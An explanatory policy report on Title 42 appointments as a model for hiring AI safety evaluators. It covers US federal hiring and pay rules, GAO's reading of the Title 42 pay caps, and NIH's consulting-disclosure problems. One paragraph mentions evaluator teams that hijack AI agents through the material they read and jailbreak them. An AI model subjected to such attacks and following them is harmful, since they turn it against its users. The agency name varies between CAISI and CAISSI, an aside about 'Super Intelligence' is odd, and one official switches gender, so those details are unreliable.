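# Title 42 appointments as a model for hiring AI safety evaluators into government

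## Federal hiring rules and AI evaluation bodies

A Title 42 appointment lets the US government hire a scientist outside the usual rules on competition and pay. It is named after the title of the US Code that contains the country's public health laws. Two provisions of that title, both dating from 1944, allow these appointments. Section 209(f) lets health agencies hire "special consultants", and section 209(g) lets them give scientists fellowships for a limited period. Only the Department of Health and Human Services and the Environmental Protection Agency may use these provisions, according to *Human Capital* (2012), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Both agencies have used them to pay some scientists more than the ordinary federal limit.

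Governments now have a similar hiring problem in artificial intelligence. The United States and Britain each have a body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both compete for staff with AI companies, which pay far more. Agencies have used Title 42 to deal with the same problem in medicine for about eighty years, including some bad ones, so it is worth studying before anyone writes a similar law for AI. Understanding what Title 42 exempts an agency from requires knowing the ordinary federal hiring rules first.

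### Why the ordinary rules exist

For much of the nineteenth century, federal jobs went largely to people with party ties or personal connections, a practice known as the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of 1883 replaced it with open competition based on qualifications. The jobs that agencies fill this way make up the competitive service, which had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, sets the hiring rules.

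Open competition gets the agency a better-qualified employee and makes it harder for a politician to give the post to a friend. The General Schedule, created by a 1949 law, applies the same thinking to pay. It is a single national scale for white-collar staff, on which pay depends on the grade of the job and hardly at all on how well the person bargains. Any law that lets a manager freely choose a scientist and set the salary gives up some of this protection, even when everyone involved is honest.

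The excepted service consists of civil-service jobs that a law, regulation or order exempts from the competitive rules. OPM's *Competitive Hiring* gives government lawyers as an example. People in these jobs do not gain "competitive status", which makes it easier for career employees to move to other federal jobs. Title 42 appointees are also outside the competitive service, because the 1944 clauses set aside the civil-service laws.

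Excepted service can bring some employees a higher salary but leave others with less job security. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order placing certain policy-related jobs in a new part of the excepted service (Kupor, 2026, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the order covers roughly 8,000 positions. Employees in those positions lose the right to appeal a dismissal to an independent body, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*.

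### One ordinary hire

CAISI might seek a computer scientist at grade 13 of the General Schedule (GS-13) to test whether a new AI model can help someone break into a computer network.

The hiring process starts with a job analysis, which lists the tasks and the skills they require. An agency can reuse an old analysis if the work hasn't changed, but OPM advises reviewing it at least yearly if the requirements are likely to change, as they surely are in AI testing. Since October 2025, a hiring committee in each agency must also approve filling every vacancy. The agency then posts a notice on USAJOBS, the government's job site, with the duties, the starting pay, the deadline and the basis for rating applicants. A 2025 White House and OPM plan added four essay questions to notices for jobs at GS-5 and above, including one on how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders.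 Three federal unions sued over the questions in November 2025.

Personnel staff next check that each applicant may legally hold the job, which usually requires US citizenship, and has the required education or experience. Until recently, many offices ranked applicants using a questionnaire on which applicants rated their own skills, often from one to five. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 plan ended this practice, and every competitive hire must now include at least one technical or alternative assessment. This is a clear improvement for hiring AI evaluators, whose job is to find out what a model can really do.

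The agency then ranks the applicants who passed. OPM's *Rule of Many Frequently Asked Questions* describes the current method, which replaced a rule limiting managers to the top three names. Each applicant gets a numerical score. Before posting the job, the agency decides how far down the list it will go, for example to a cut-off score, the top 15 names or the top quarter. It must send the hiring manager at least three names for each vacancy. Agencies may instead sort applicants into broad groups such as "best qualified".

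Veterans' preference is applied at this point. Eligible veterans get five or ten extra points on a passing score and come first in a tie. Veterans with a service-connected disability rated at 10% or more go to the top of the list regardless of score. In OPM's example, ten people apply for three analyst jobs with a cut-off of 95. A non-veteran has the best test score, 96, but ranks third, behind a disabled veteran who scored 85 and another preference holder who scored 86. The automatic move to the top does not apply to scientific and professional jobs at GS-9 and above, so the non-veteran would rank second for a research post.

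A manager then interviews the leading candidates and makes an offer. Agencies have wide discretion over how many people to interview and what to ask them, but much less over the salary.

### Grade, step and ceiling

The General Schedule has 15 grades, each with 10 steps. Each job has a grade, and a new employee normally starts at step 1 of that grade and moves up the steps with time, though an agency can start someone at a higher step for superior qualifications. Employees also receive a locality payment, which in 2026 ranges from 17.06% to 46.34% of base pay, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

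The table covers Washington and San Francisco because CAISSI has offices in both cities, as NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* notes. Base pay comes from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* and Washington pay from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. San Francisco pay is base pay increased by the 46.34% rate in FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*.

| Grade and step | Base pay | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
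| GS-9, step 1 | $52,727 | $70,623 | $77,161 |
| GS-13, step 1 | $90,925 | $121,785 | $133,060 |
| GS-15, step 1 | $126,384 | $169,279 | $184,950 |
| GS-15, step 10 | $164,301 | $197,200 (cap) | $197,200 (cap) |

The cap comes from a second scale, the Executive Schedule, which sets pay for the highest officials. In 2026 it runs from $184,900 at Level V to $253,100 at Level I, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. Congress also uses these levels to cap other federal pay, and General Schedule pay is capped at Level IV, $197,200. Without the cap, the top step of GS-15 in Washington would pay about $220,000. In San Francisco, GS-15 pay reaches the cap at step 3, so a senior tester there soon stops getting raises for experience.

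Agencies have some senior scientific posts above GS-15. These pay up to $228,000, or $209,600 if OPM has not certified the agency's appraisal system for them, with no locality payment. To pay a researcher more, a manager must hire under a different law.

### Two shortcuts inside the ordinary rules

Speed and pay are separate problems in federal hiring, though critics often treat them as one. Agencies can already hire faster by using direct-hire authority, which lets them take any qualified applicant without rating, ranking or veterans' preference. OPM grants this authority where it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. The agency must still advertise the job, check qualifications and follow the normal pay tables.

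One such authority covers AI-related jobs from GS-9 to GS-15 across the government. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists it as running from December 2023 until the end of 2028, unless OPM withdraws it sooner. CAISI could use it to hire the hypothetical GS-13 tester.

The other shortcut is the term appointment, a job with an end date, usually limited to four years. Since 2022, the regulations in the eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment* have allowed terms of up to ten years in listed scientific and technical fields, including information technology and the mathematical sciences group, which includes computer scientists. The job ends automatically when the term does, and the employee gains no competitive status from it. An agency can use direct hire to fill a term post.

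Under federal hiring rules, an AI evaluation body can already hire fairly quickly and for a fixed period, but it cannot pay a GS-13 tester in Washington much more than $158,000, the top step of that grade. The largest change under a Title 42 authority would be higher pay.

### The conflict rule and its remedies

Federal ethics law applies to officials regardless of how they were hired. Its central provision, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, 2009), covers every officer and employee of the executive branch, so it applies to Title 42 scientists as well as General Schedule employees. Officials commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advice and recommendations count as taking part. The rule also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a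 minor child, or any company with which the official is negotiating about a future job.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) oversees the federal conflict-of-interest rules. Its *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) restates the test that a matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on an employee's financial interest. Evaluating a specific company's model seems to meet that test for an evaluator who holds the company's shares, at least where a bad result could lower their value.

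OGE's *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* explains what an agency can do about it. Small shareholdings may fall under a standing exemption, and then nobody need do anything. Otherwise there are three main remedies:

- **Recusal** means staying out of the matter. It is often the right answer, but it fails when nobody else can do the work or when the matter is central to the person's job.
- **Divestiture** means selling the asset. An official who first gets a certificate from OGE may defer the capital gains tax by reinvesting the proceeds in permitted property.
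- **A waiver** is written permission to take part anyway. The official responsible for the appointment must decide in advance that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity in the work. Agencies generally consider one only where recusal and divestiture are both unreasonable.

These rules work only if the agency knows what its people own, so many officials must report their finances. Senior officials file public disclosure reports. The Office of Government Ethics posts the reports of the President, the Vice President and appointees at the top two levels of the Executive Schedule on its website, and anyone can request the others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*.

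Employees below the senior ranks file confidential financial reports if they exercise discretion in sensitive areas such as contracts, grants, or regulating and auditing outside organizations. A GS-13 tester would file this kind of report, if any. Only the government sees these reports, which omit the value of each asset, as OGE's *Confidential Financial Disclosure* explains. A report could therefore show that an evaluator owns shares in an AI company without showing whether they are worth $5,000 or $5 million.

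### What an AI evaluation body does

CAISSI's staff try to make AI models do things their developers want to prevent, and measure how far they succeed. (NIST now writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where most people write "AI".) NIST says they work in small teams with different specialties. The cyber team measures how well a model finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them, using both automated tests and human help. A chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks for skills such as designing biological molecules. Another team attacks AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It tries to hijack them through the material they read, or to get around their safeguards with prompts, which is known as jailbreaking.

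Other staff study how much faster people work with AI, build the software that runs large batches of tests at short notice, and write memos for officials who must act on the results. They also work with the leading companies to test models before release.

The work calls for software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biological security, and measurement scientists who can tell a sound test from a misleading one. The jobs are in person and open only to US citizens, whereas another clause of Section 209 allows noncitizens to serve as consultants and fellows. As of September 30, 2026, none of CAISSI's teams was hiring.

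People with these skills mostly work at the companies whose models need testing, most likely because those companies control access to the models. A researcher learns what a frontier model can do, and how to get it to do it, by working with one for months, and before release the company that built it decides who can do that. The same companies own the computers that large experiments need. Universities, independent testing groups and other agencies also have able people, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. But someone who has recently trained or attacked the most advanced models has probably done so as a company employee, and may well have been paid partly in shares.

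CAISSI depends heavily on its credibility. Companies bring their models to it voluntarily, so it cannot rely on legal force as a drug regulator can. Its findings are worth little if the public suspects that the testers were protecting their own investments, or if honest testers miss something that a more experienced person would have caught. Title 42 was an attempt to bring experienced people into government by loosening the rules on hiring and pay. Can a similar law bring in the people who know these models best without weakening public trust?

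## 1937 to 1998: a consultant clause and its pay limits

The law behind Title 42 appointments began with cancer research. In August 1937, Congress created the National Cancer Institute as a division of the Public Health Service, the federal body that ran the national quarantine, treated merchant sailors and did medical research. The founding act, *To provide for, foster, and aid in coordinating research relating to cancer* (1937), let the Surgeon General, who led the Service, bring in outsiders in two ways. He could set up research fellowships, with whatever stipends he thought necessary to attract the "most brilliant and promising research fellows" from the United States or abroad. He could also secure "the assistance and advice of experts, scholars, and consultants" for as long as seemed advisable.

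Neither power came with an exemption from the civil-service laws. Congress added the exemption seven years later in the *Public Health Service Act* (1944), which gave the whole Service versions of both powers. The cancer institute had probably already been hiring outside the usual rules. According to GAO's legal opinion *Pay for Consultants and Scientists Appointed under Title 42* (2012), the House committee's report on the 1944 bill described the exemptions as confirming the existing situation.

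The clauses attracted little notice at the time. The 1944 act mainly consolidated half a century of health law and added some new programs. *Public Health Service Act, 1944* (1944), an article in the Service's weekly journal, described the tuberculosis program, the grants to states and the new commissions for nurses, but did not mention consultants.

### What the two clauses say

Section 209(f) lets the Service employ special consultants "to assist and advise in the operations of the Service". The Service may appoint them "without regard to the civil-service laws", and the 1944 text also let it set their pay "without regard to the Classification Act of 1923".

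The first exemption, which covers appointment, frees the Service from the formal competition that an ordinary hire requires, but the appointee is still subject to some civil-service law. In 2006 a federal district court considered the case of two scientists who had lost their fellowships under section 209(g), which has the same wording. The court concluded that Congress had wanted flexibility in hiring and had not meant to set aside every civil-service law. It placed the fellows in the excepted service, as the board that hears federal employees' appeals had already done with section 209(f) consultants.

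The second exemption let an agency using section 209(f) ignore the federal pay grades. The Classification Act of 1923 sorted federal jobs into grades with set salaries, and the 1949 law that created the General Schedule replaced that act.

Section 209(g) lets the Surgeon General choose "individual scientists" for fellowships and assign them "for studies or investigations either in this country or abroad". It has the same two exemptions. It also refers to the "terms" of the fellowships, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepts that every appointment under it is for a limited time. Under the regulations in force in 2012, a fellowship could initially last up to five years, and each extension could add up to five more.

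Section 209(f) does not mention a term. Congress did not define a special consultant, limit how many the Service could hire or set a maximum salary. Both clauses begin "In accordance with regulations", which left those matters to rules that the Surgeon General would write and his superior would approve. An agency can change its own rules much more easily than Congress can amend a law.

The current US Code text of section 209 omits the words about pay because the Code's editors considered them obsolete. Counsel Stack's *Appointment of personnel* reproduces the editors' note explaining why. The 1949 law repealed the 1923 act and required references to the old act to be treated as references to the new one. But under another subsection, this rule did not change which jobs the 1949 law covered. The editors therefore concluded that the consultants' exemption from the pay grades ended in 1949.

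GAO disagreed. Congress has never enacted Title 42 of the Code as law in its own right, so where the Code differs from the act that Congress passed in 1944, the act prevails. That is a good reason to read the missing words back into the clause, but it doesn't fully answer the editors, who were asking what effect the words still had after 1949. GAO cited the instruction to update old references but did not discuss the subsection that limited it. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI evaluators should state the pay exemption directly rather than by reference to another act that Congress may later replace.

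### Who may use them

In the 1944 act, Congress defined "the Service" as the Public Health Service, and this definition determines which agencies can make Title 42 appointments. HHS told GAO in 2011 that the Service had 12 components, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Indian Health Service.

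The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is not one of them, gained access in 2005 through a sentence in its annual appropriations act that let it make a few appointments "under the authority provided in 42 U.S.C. § 209".

No such sentence applies to the Commerce Department, so CAISI cannot hire anyone under section 209(f) or 209(g), even for scientific jobs. Congress could presumably give Commerce the same access with an equally short sentence, but Commerce would then face the same seventy-year-old confusion about pay.

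### From part-time advisers to permanent staff

The first regulations came out in the autumn of 1947. They limited fellowships to 16 months, renewable. A consultant could work no more than half the working days in a fiscal year, roughly 130 days, unless the Service's parent agency allowed more because of special circumstances. This limit fit the ordinary meaning of "consultant", since a professor might advise the Service for part of the year and keep a university post.

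Also in 1947, a Public Health Service official responsible for approving payments asked GAO whether two recent laws limited what a consultant could earn. GAO said the first, a 1945 ceiling of $10,000 on federal pay, did not apply because it covered only people paid under the Classification Act. The second, a 1946 law on temporary experts and consultants, had its own pay cap. It referred to obtaining services "by contract", while the Service had appointed its consultant, but GAO found no sign that Congress had cared about the difference and ruled that the cap applied. Three years after the 1944 act, special consultants were therefore outside the pay grades but subject to a different pay limit.

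By 1956 the pay limit was making it harder to hire. James Shannon, the director of NIH, told a House subcommittee that the institutes could bring in scientists from outside laboratories and clinics but could pay them no more than a grade 15 civil servant, or $12,600. Congress responded with a provision in the year's appropriations act allowing up to $15,000, 19% more. The House had offered the higher limit only to NIH. After the Public Health Service complained that this was unfair to its other branches, the Senate committee recommended extending it to all of them.

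The hearings suggest that the 1956 limit was meant to loosen a restriction, because the Service believed it was already under a lower pay ceiling and wanted Congress to raise it. GAO could not find out why the Service believed this, but GAO's own 1947 ruling seems the most likely reason. HHS later treated the 1956 limit as a restriction, telling GAO in 2011 that a cap in an appropriations act supported the view that the pay authority was otherwise unlimited.

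Congress repeated the provision every year and raised the pay limit to $19,000 for fiscal 1960 and $24,500 for fiscal 1965. From 1970 it tied the limit to the pay of GS-18, then the top grade of the General Schedule. Throughout, the limit applied to consultants and scientists appointed "for limited periods of time". In 1956 that phrase seemed to cover everyone, since the regulations put a time limit on every appointment. Practice may already have been looser, since Shannon spoke of bringing people in for "indefinite periods". GAO said it did not know what the Service was actually doing.

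Permanent jobs became possible in 1966, during a reorganization. In June all the Service's functions passed to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department later became HHS. In September the Service revised its fellowship rules, creating a separate category of "service fellowships". It skipped the usual public comment, according to the notice in the Federal Register (1966). In October the department revised the consultant rules "to reflect current requirements" and deleted the limit on working days.

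According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, the consultant regulation has not changed since. The Service may still appoint special consultants only when it cannot get the people it needs through a regular civil-service appointment or at regular pay. The agency decides how long they stay.

Congress went on capping the pay of people appointed "for limited periods of time" even though the department could now appoint consultants with no end date, so those consultants fell outside the cap. In the appropriations act for fiscal 1993, Congress made the limit permanent and kept the old phrase. The department could now use a clause meant for advisers to make career appointments with no pay ceiling written for them, although Congress had never voted on whether to allow this. The department's lawyers noticed the gap and relied on it, and from 1999 HHS used section 209(f) to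 employ full-time scientists.

### GAO's opinion of 2012

Four members of the House asked GAO whether any law capped Title 42 pay. In opinion B-323357, issued in July 2012, GAO examined the possible caps one at a time.

Limits in appropriations acts normally expire with the fiscal year, but Congress had applied the 1993 pay cap to "subsequent" appropriations acts for labor, health and education. GAO took that word as a sign that the cap was permanent, and HHS agreed.

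Congress had tied the Title 42 pay cap to the highest salary for senior-level federal posts, which in 1993 was Level IV of the Executive Schedule. In 2008 it allowed some agencies to pay people in those posts up to Level II. OPM instructed agencies to read older laws as still referring to the older maximum, so the Title 42 cap stayed at Level IV. In 2012 that was $155,500, with no locality payment on top.

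GAO traced the phrase "for limited periods of time" back to the half-year rule of 1947 and accepted HHS's view that it excluded consultants with no end date from the cap. The cap also applied only to money from the labor, health and education appropriations acts. The FDA, the Indian Health Service and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, all parts of the Public Health Service, got their money from other acts, so even their fixed-term appointees were exempt. This difference comes entirely from how Congress divides up the budget and has nothing to do with the agencies' work.

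That left a large group with no specific pay cap, so GAO considered two general caps in Title 5, the part of the US Code that governs federal employment.

Section 3109, the current form of the 1946 law on temporary experts and consultants, limits their pay to the top GS-15 rate unless another law allows more. GAO had applied this cap to special consultants in 1947, but it now overruled that decision. For more than twenty years, Congress had set separate but identical limits for section 3109 consultants and Title 42 appointees in the same appropriations acts. The second limit would have been unnecessary if the first already covered Title 42 appointees. In 1992 Congress had also put OPM in charge of section 3109, and OPM's regulations excluded consultants hired under other laws. GAO deferred to OPM under a Supreme Court doctrine that favored an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.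 The Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the argument from OPM's regulations now carries less weight, but the argument from the duplicate limits is unaffected.

Section 5373, the harder case, dates from 1964 and stops agency heads from setting anyone's basic pay above Level IV "notwithstanding the provisions of other statutes". Its listed exceptions include the banking regulators, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Central Intelligence Agency, but not Title 42. In 1983, a federal appeals court held that the cap applied even to the crews of government ships, whose pay the law tied to shipping industry rates.

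HHS argued that its appointees were exempt from the pay cap in section 5373 of Title 5 because the 1944 act set aside "the civil-service laws". GAO rejected this argument because those words govern how the Service appoints people, and a separate clause governs pay. That clause sets aside only the Classification Act, whose successor provisions are in a different part of Title 5 from section 5373. GAO acknowledged that one could reasonably conclude from this that the cap applied.

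It nevertheless concluded that section 5373 did not cover Title 42 appointees, based on what Congress had done later. After 1964, Congress passed a separate pay limit for these appointees every year, and in 1993 it made permanent a limit at Level IV, the same limit that section 5373 already set. These separate limits would have been unnecessary if section 5373 had covered the appointees.

I would not put much weight on the annual provisions alone.

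Congress had been copying them forward since 1956, eight years before section 5373 existed, and may not have asked whether they were still needed. The EPA's history is better evidence. During hearings on its 2009 budget, the EPA told a House subcommittee that no statute or regulation capped the pay of its Title 42 scientists and that its own policy set a limit of $250,000. Congress then enlarged and extended the EPA's authority, so legislators who had been told of salaries far above Level IV chose to continue them. This is stronger evidence of what Congress thought in 2009 than of what it thought in 1964.

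GAO concluded only that "we do not object to HHS's interpretation of its pay authority". It had found no court decision that settled the matter. HHS's authority to pay indefinite appointees more than Level IV is thus inferred from what Congress did later, though the plain wording of section 5373 suggests that HHS lacks it. Other pay laws avoid this problem by expressly exempting themselves from section 5373, and a law for AI evaluators could do the same in one line.

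### Two scientists at one institute

Suppose two immunologists with the same experience and similar duties worked at the same NIH institute in 2012, both as special consultants under section 209(f). One had a five-year appointment, and the other's appointment had no end date.

In 2012, the 1993 provision capped the first scientist's base pay at $155,500. On GAO's reading, no statute capped the second scientist's pay, and only department policy limited it. Three years later, HHS (2015) issued a policy that let agencies set base pay for indefinite appointees as high as $275,000 on their own authority, which was $119,500 above the 2012 cap, and higher with the Secretary's approval. The policy kept time-limited staff under the 1993 provision.

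A third immunologist with a five-year appointment at the FDA would have had no statutory cap either.

| Appointment in 2012 | Statutory cap on base pay, as GAO read the law |
|---|---|
| NIH, section 209(f), fixed term | $155,500 |
| NIH, section 209(f), indefinite | None |
| NIH, section 209(g) fellowship | $155,500 |
| FDA, either section | None |

An NIH manager who wanted to pay the first scientist more could have offered an appointment with no end date. The law therefore gave agencies a reason to make permanent commitments even when they needed only a few years' work. According to HHS, someone on an indefinite appointment "may serve an entire Federal career".

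The 1993 rule capped pay only for fixed-term appointments, which makes it a poor fit for AI evaluation. A testing body might well want a company researcher for two or three years, while that person's knowledge of the latest models is fresh, and would have to offer a high salary to get one. The cap, Level IV of the Executive Schedule, is also the ceiling on General Schedule pay, so a fixed-term Title 42 post at NIH could pay no more than the top of the ordinary scale.

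GAO ended its opinion by suggesting that Congress amend sections 209(f) and 209(g) if it wanted to cap pay. Congress has not done so. Counsel Stack's amendment history, which runs into 2026, shows that Congress renumbered the two clauses in 1948 and 1956 but did not change their substance. Congress last amended section 209 in March 2020, to rename the reserve corps of the Service's uniformed officers.

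## 1999 to 2005: undisclosed industry consulting at the National Institutes of Health

Full-time hiring under section 209(f) began in 1999. By 2003 some of the best-paid scientists at NIH were also consulting for drug companies, and the public could not look up what many of them earned from it.

NIH lifted its limits on paid consulting in 1995, four years before it began hiring scientists under section 209(f), so Title 42 was not the cause of the consulting, despite the timing. Title 42 did harm because a rule tied public disclosure to an employee's pay plan, and scientists who moved to the new appointments no longer had to file public reports on their outside income, even if they earned more than the Vice President.

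### The pay model of 2001

NIH had long used section 209(g) to appoint scientists with doctorates. Section 209(f) also let it hire people for science policy, administration and the evaluation of research. In 2001 NIH set up the Title 42 Pay Model, a salary scale for appointments under both sections that ran from $38,000 to $200,000. Committees in each institute and NIH-wide committees applied it.

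These figures come from NIH's *National Institutes of Health Blue Ribbon Panel on Conflict of Interest Policies* (2004), the report of an advisory panel that NIH's director set up to examine the agency's ethics rules. The panel described the $200,000 ceiling as health department policy and believed that no law set a limit. In 2012, GAO concluded that a law did set a limit for scientists on fixed terms.

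Most appointees earned far less than the ceiling. Median pay under the model was $96,589 in January 2004, five years after the change, which a senior scientist on the General Schedule could also earn. NIH's research hospital also ran a pilot scheme that used section 209(f), the clause for special consultants, for 484 nurses and other health staff, with median pay of $64,473.

The panel thought the new pay ranges had made NIH more competitive for early and mid-career staff. Among research staff, only the most senior leaders and the staff clinicians still earned less than the market rate. This matters to the dispute over consulting because NIH's defenders said scientists needed outside income to make up for low government pay.

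### How NIH came to drop its consulting limits

From 1988 to 1995, NIH had fairly strict rules on outside work. In their final form, they capped payments from any one source at $25,000, or $50,000 with special approval, and limited paid outside work to 500 hours. Employees could not take stock as payment. Laboratory scientists could not work for a company that had dealings with their laboratory or branch. Institute directors and other top officials could not consult for companies at all, though they could still do outside work such as writing, editing and treating patients.

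These limits were legally weak because NIH had set them only in a written policy. In 1993 OGE had issued a single set of ethical standards for the whole executive branch, and an agency that wanted stricter rules then had to put them in a supplemental regulation and get OGE's agreement. In a 1995 audit, OGE pointed out that NIH had not done so.

The health department could have saved the limits by turning them into a regulation. OGE told the department so at the time, according to Marilyn Glynn, who was OGE's acting director in 2004 (Glynn, 2004, *Labor-HHS Subcommittee Hearing on Avoiding Conflicts of Interest at NIH*). The department issued a supplemental regulation in 1996, with special rules for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but none for NIH.

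In November 1995 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, had already withdrawn the old policy, both to match the new government-wide standards and to "strengthen our ability to recruit", a phrase that Greenwood (2004) later quoted to the agency in *NIH Ethics Concerns*. The legal problem explains why the policy had to go in 1995, but not why nothing replaced it. The reason was probably a belief that the limits put off good scientists.

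NIH employees could now earn any amount from companies, work any number of hours in their own time and take payment in stock. The work still could not relate to their official duties, they needed approval in advance, and the criminal conflict-of-interest rule applied. But scientists could now consult for a company that was collaborating with their own laboratory, provided they were not personally involved in the collaboration.

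The approval process had a poor record even under the stricter rules. OGE found in 1991 that NIH had rejected fewer than 1% of more than 4,000 requests. Of the 553 requests that OGE examined, NIH had approved about 40% after the activity had taken place. The 1995 audit found a much better system, but the limits that system was meant to enforce were about to end.

### How a pay plan could hide outside income

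The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires certain officials to file public reports on their finances. Members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of career managers, must always file. Senior employees on alternative pay systems must file publicly if their "rate of basic pay" is at least 120% of the lowest rate for GS-15. In January 2004 that lowest rate was $87,439, so the threshold was $104,927.

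Someone paid $180,000 would seem to pass this test. In late 1997 the health department's chief ethics official asked OGE what the phrase meant for the Senior Biomedical Research Service, a separate corps of scientists that Congress had created in 1990 under another section of Title 42. The service's pay ran in a single band from the bottom of GS-15 to Level I of the Executive Schedule, with no steps or grades.

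OGE replied in February 1998 that "rate of basic pay" means the lowest pay authorized for the employee's grade, relying on its own earlier opinions about the act's wording and history. The new corps had a single pay band that started at the bottom of GS-15. The threshold for public filing was 120% of that amount, so nobody in the corps had to file publicly, whatever they earned.

The same reasoning exempted Title 42 appointees even more clearly, because the pay model started at $38,000 and the clauses themselves set no minimum pay. An NIH scientist paid $200,000 therefore counted as below the $104,927 threshold.

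| Pay system at NIH, January 2004 | Pay range | Public financial report |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $17,152 to $124,783 | No |
| Senior Executive Service | $131,342 to $142,500 | Yes |
| Senior Biomedical Research Service | Bottom of GS-15 to Executive Schedule Level I | No |
| Title 42 Pay Model | $38,000 to $200,000 | No |

OGE's reading works well enough for narrow grades, where everyone earns close to the minimum, but it fails for a band whose maximum pay is five times its minimum. Under that reading, NIH could have avoided the problem by giving its senior scientists a separate grade starting at, say, $110,000, since everyone in that grade would then have filed publicly.

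Glynn defended the opinion before a Senate subcommittee in January 2004. She said that the crucial factor under the act was an official's level of responsibility, not the amount of pay. In recent years, she said, Congress had created salary plans that paid doctors and other specialists well for their skills, and a high salary under such a plan did not make someone a senior official. She added that Congress had also wanted to balance the public's right to know against employees' privacy.

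That defense is reasonable for a well-paid surgeon who runs nothing, but much weaker for a laboratory chief. OGE had admitted in 1998 that some highly paid people would escape public filing, and said that Congress could amend the act if it disliked the result. It added that confidential reports served the same goal, mainly preventing conflicts of interest. But confidential reports cannot serve the second purpose of public reports that Glynn described to the senators, which was public confidence. For that purpose, he said, disclosure was "an end in itself".

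The confidential reports, which about 5,500 NIH employees filed in 2003, were not very good at preventing conflicts either. The form asked for sources of outside income above $200 but, as with assets, not for the amounts. Institutes also differed over who had to file. Some required a report from every project officer, while others required one only from those above GS-12 or GS-13.

NIH officials told reporters in 2003 that the OGE opinion had given them discretion to bypass public disclosure. Glynn said this was "simply not true", because neither NIH nor its employees could decide who was exempt. She was right about the law, but NIH did decide which pay plan to put a scientist on, and it could ask OGE to declare that a particular post was equivalent to one that already required public filing.

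NIH had known about the second option since at least June 1994, when it asked OGE to designate its institute directors as public filers. OGE wanted more details about the posts, and NIH never sent them. The directors kept filing public reports voluntarily, which hid the lack of a requirement at the most senior level.

None of this shows that NIH moved people to Title 42 to hide their income. A spokesman said the new pay plans were meant to attract and retain the best scientists. The panel called the exemption an "accident of legislative and regulatory history", though NIH left it in place for about six years.

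### The Los Angeles Times investigation

In December 2003, the Los Angeles Times investigation *Stealth Merger* documented hundreds of consulting payments from companies to senior NIH officials. It found that 2,259 NIH employees earned more than that year's threshold of $102,168, but only 127 of them, about 6%, filed public reports. The number of public filers had fallen by about 64% between 1997 and 2002. At each of the 34 other federal agencies the newspaper surveyed, a larger share of the best-paid staff filed publicly.

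The cases of three scientists it named help separate the effect of Title 42 from the effect of the 1995 decision. Stephen Katz, who directed the institute for arthritis and skin diseases, still filed public reports. They showed between $476,369 and $616,365 in fees from seven companies over ten years, so full disclosure had not stopped his consulting. Katz said that he always had official permission, did the work outside his NIH hours and relied partly on the Varmus memo.

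Ronald Germain and Jeffrey Schlom were leading laboratory scientists with NIH salaries of about $180,000. Germain had earned more than $1.4 million in company fees over eleven years, and Schlom $331,500 over ten. Both said that NIH had authorized the work and that it had not harmed their government research. Within roughly the previous year, NIH had moved both men to pay plans that exempted them from public filing. Both probably held Title 42 appointments, since the Senior Biomedical Research Service could not pay salaries that high.

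Nearly all of their consulting therefore came before the change of pay plan, which rules out Title 42 as its cause. But the change meant that a reporter could no longer have added up either man's fees from public reports.

The investigation also found problems with recusal, which NIH used to manage most of these arrangements and enforced on an honor system. In June 1999 a patient died of a complication from an experimental treatment in a kidney study run by Katz's institute. The drug came from Schering AG, which was paying Katz as a consultant. He had signed a recusal covering the company, but he said he did not know at the time that it made the drug. The Los Angeles Times reported another case in which a diabetes researcher who had signed a recusal still took part in a series of decisions affecting a company that employed him. He declined to comment.

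Recusal depends on officials knowing which decisions affect the company that pays them. Even when it works, the decision may fall to someone who knows far less about the matter, because an institute director cannot hand it down to a subordinate and has to send it up to someone in the NIH director's office.

### Congress and the inspector general

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing in January 2004, and a House subcommittee held three more in May and June. James Greenwood, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House hearings, compared the arrangement to a "swivel chair" because officials no longer had to leave the government to work for industry.

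Greenwood's committee had been trying since December to find out how much companies had paid NIH scientists. NIH replied that it could only ask its employees to volunteer the figures for past contracts, and many reportedly did not answer. Greenwood announced that he would ask the drug companies instead. Before the committee began investigating, he said, employees did not have to tell NIH the amounts. The agency's ethics officers had therefore been approving contracts without knowing what they were worth.

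The health department's inspector general reviewed the process for approving outside activities. *Outside Activities of Senior-Level NIH Employees* examined every request that senior employees had submitted from 2001 to 2003, along with the supporting documents, and drew on interviews with each institute's ethics staff. It counted employees as senior only if they had to file public disclosure reports in February 2004. This excluded most of the well-paid scientists on Title 42 appointments, the group Congress was most worried about, because they did not have to file these reports.

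### The Blue Ribbon Panel

Elias Zerhouni, NIH's director since 2002, appointed the panel in January 2004. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, chaired it. The panel finished its work in 66 days. It heard more than 30 witnesses and interviewed all 27 directors of NIH's institutes and centers, but it did not investigate individual cases.

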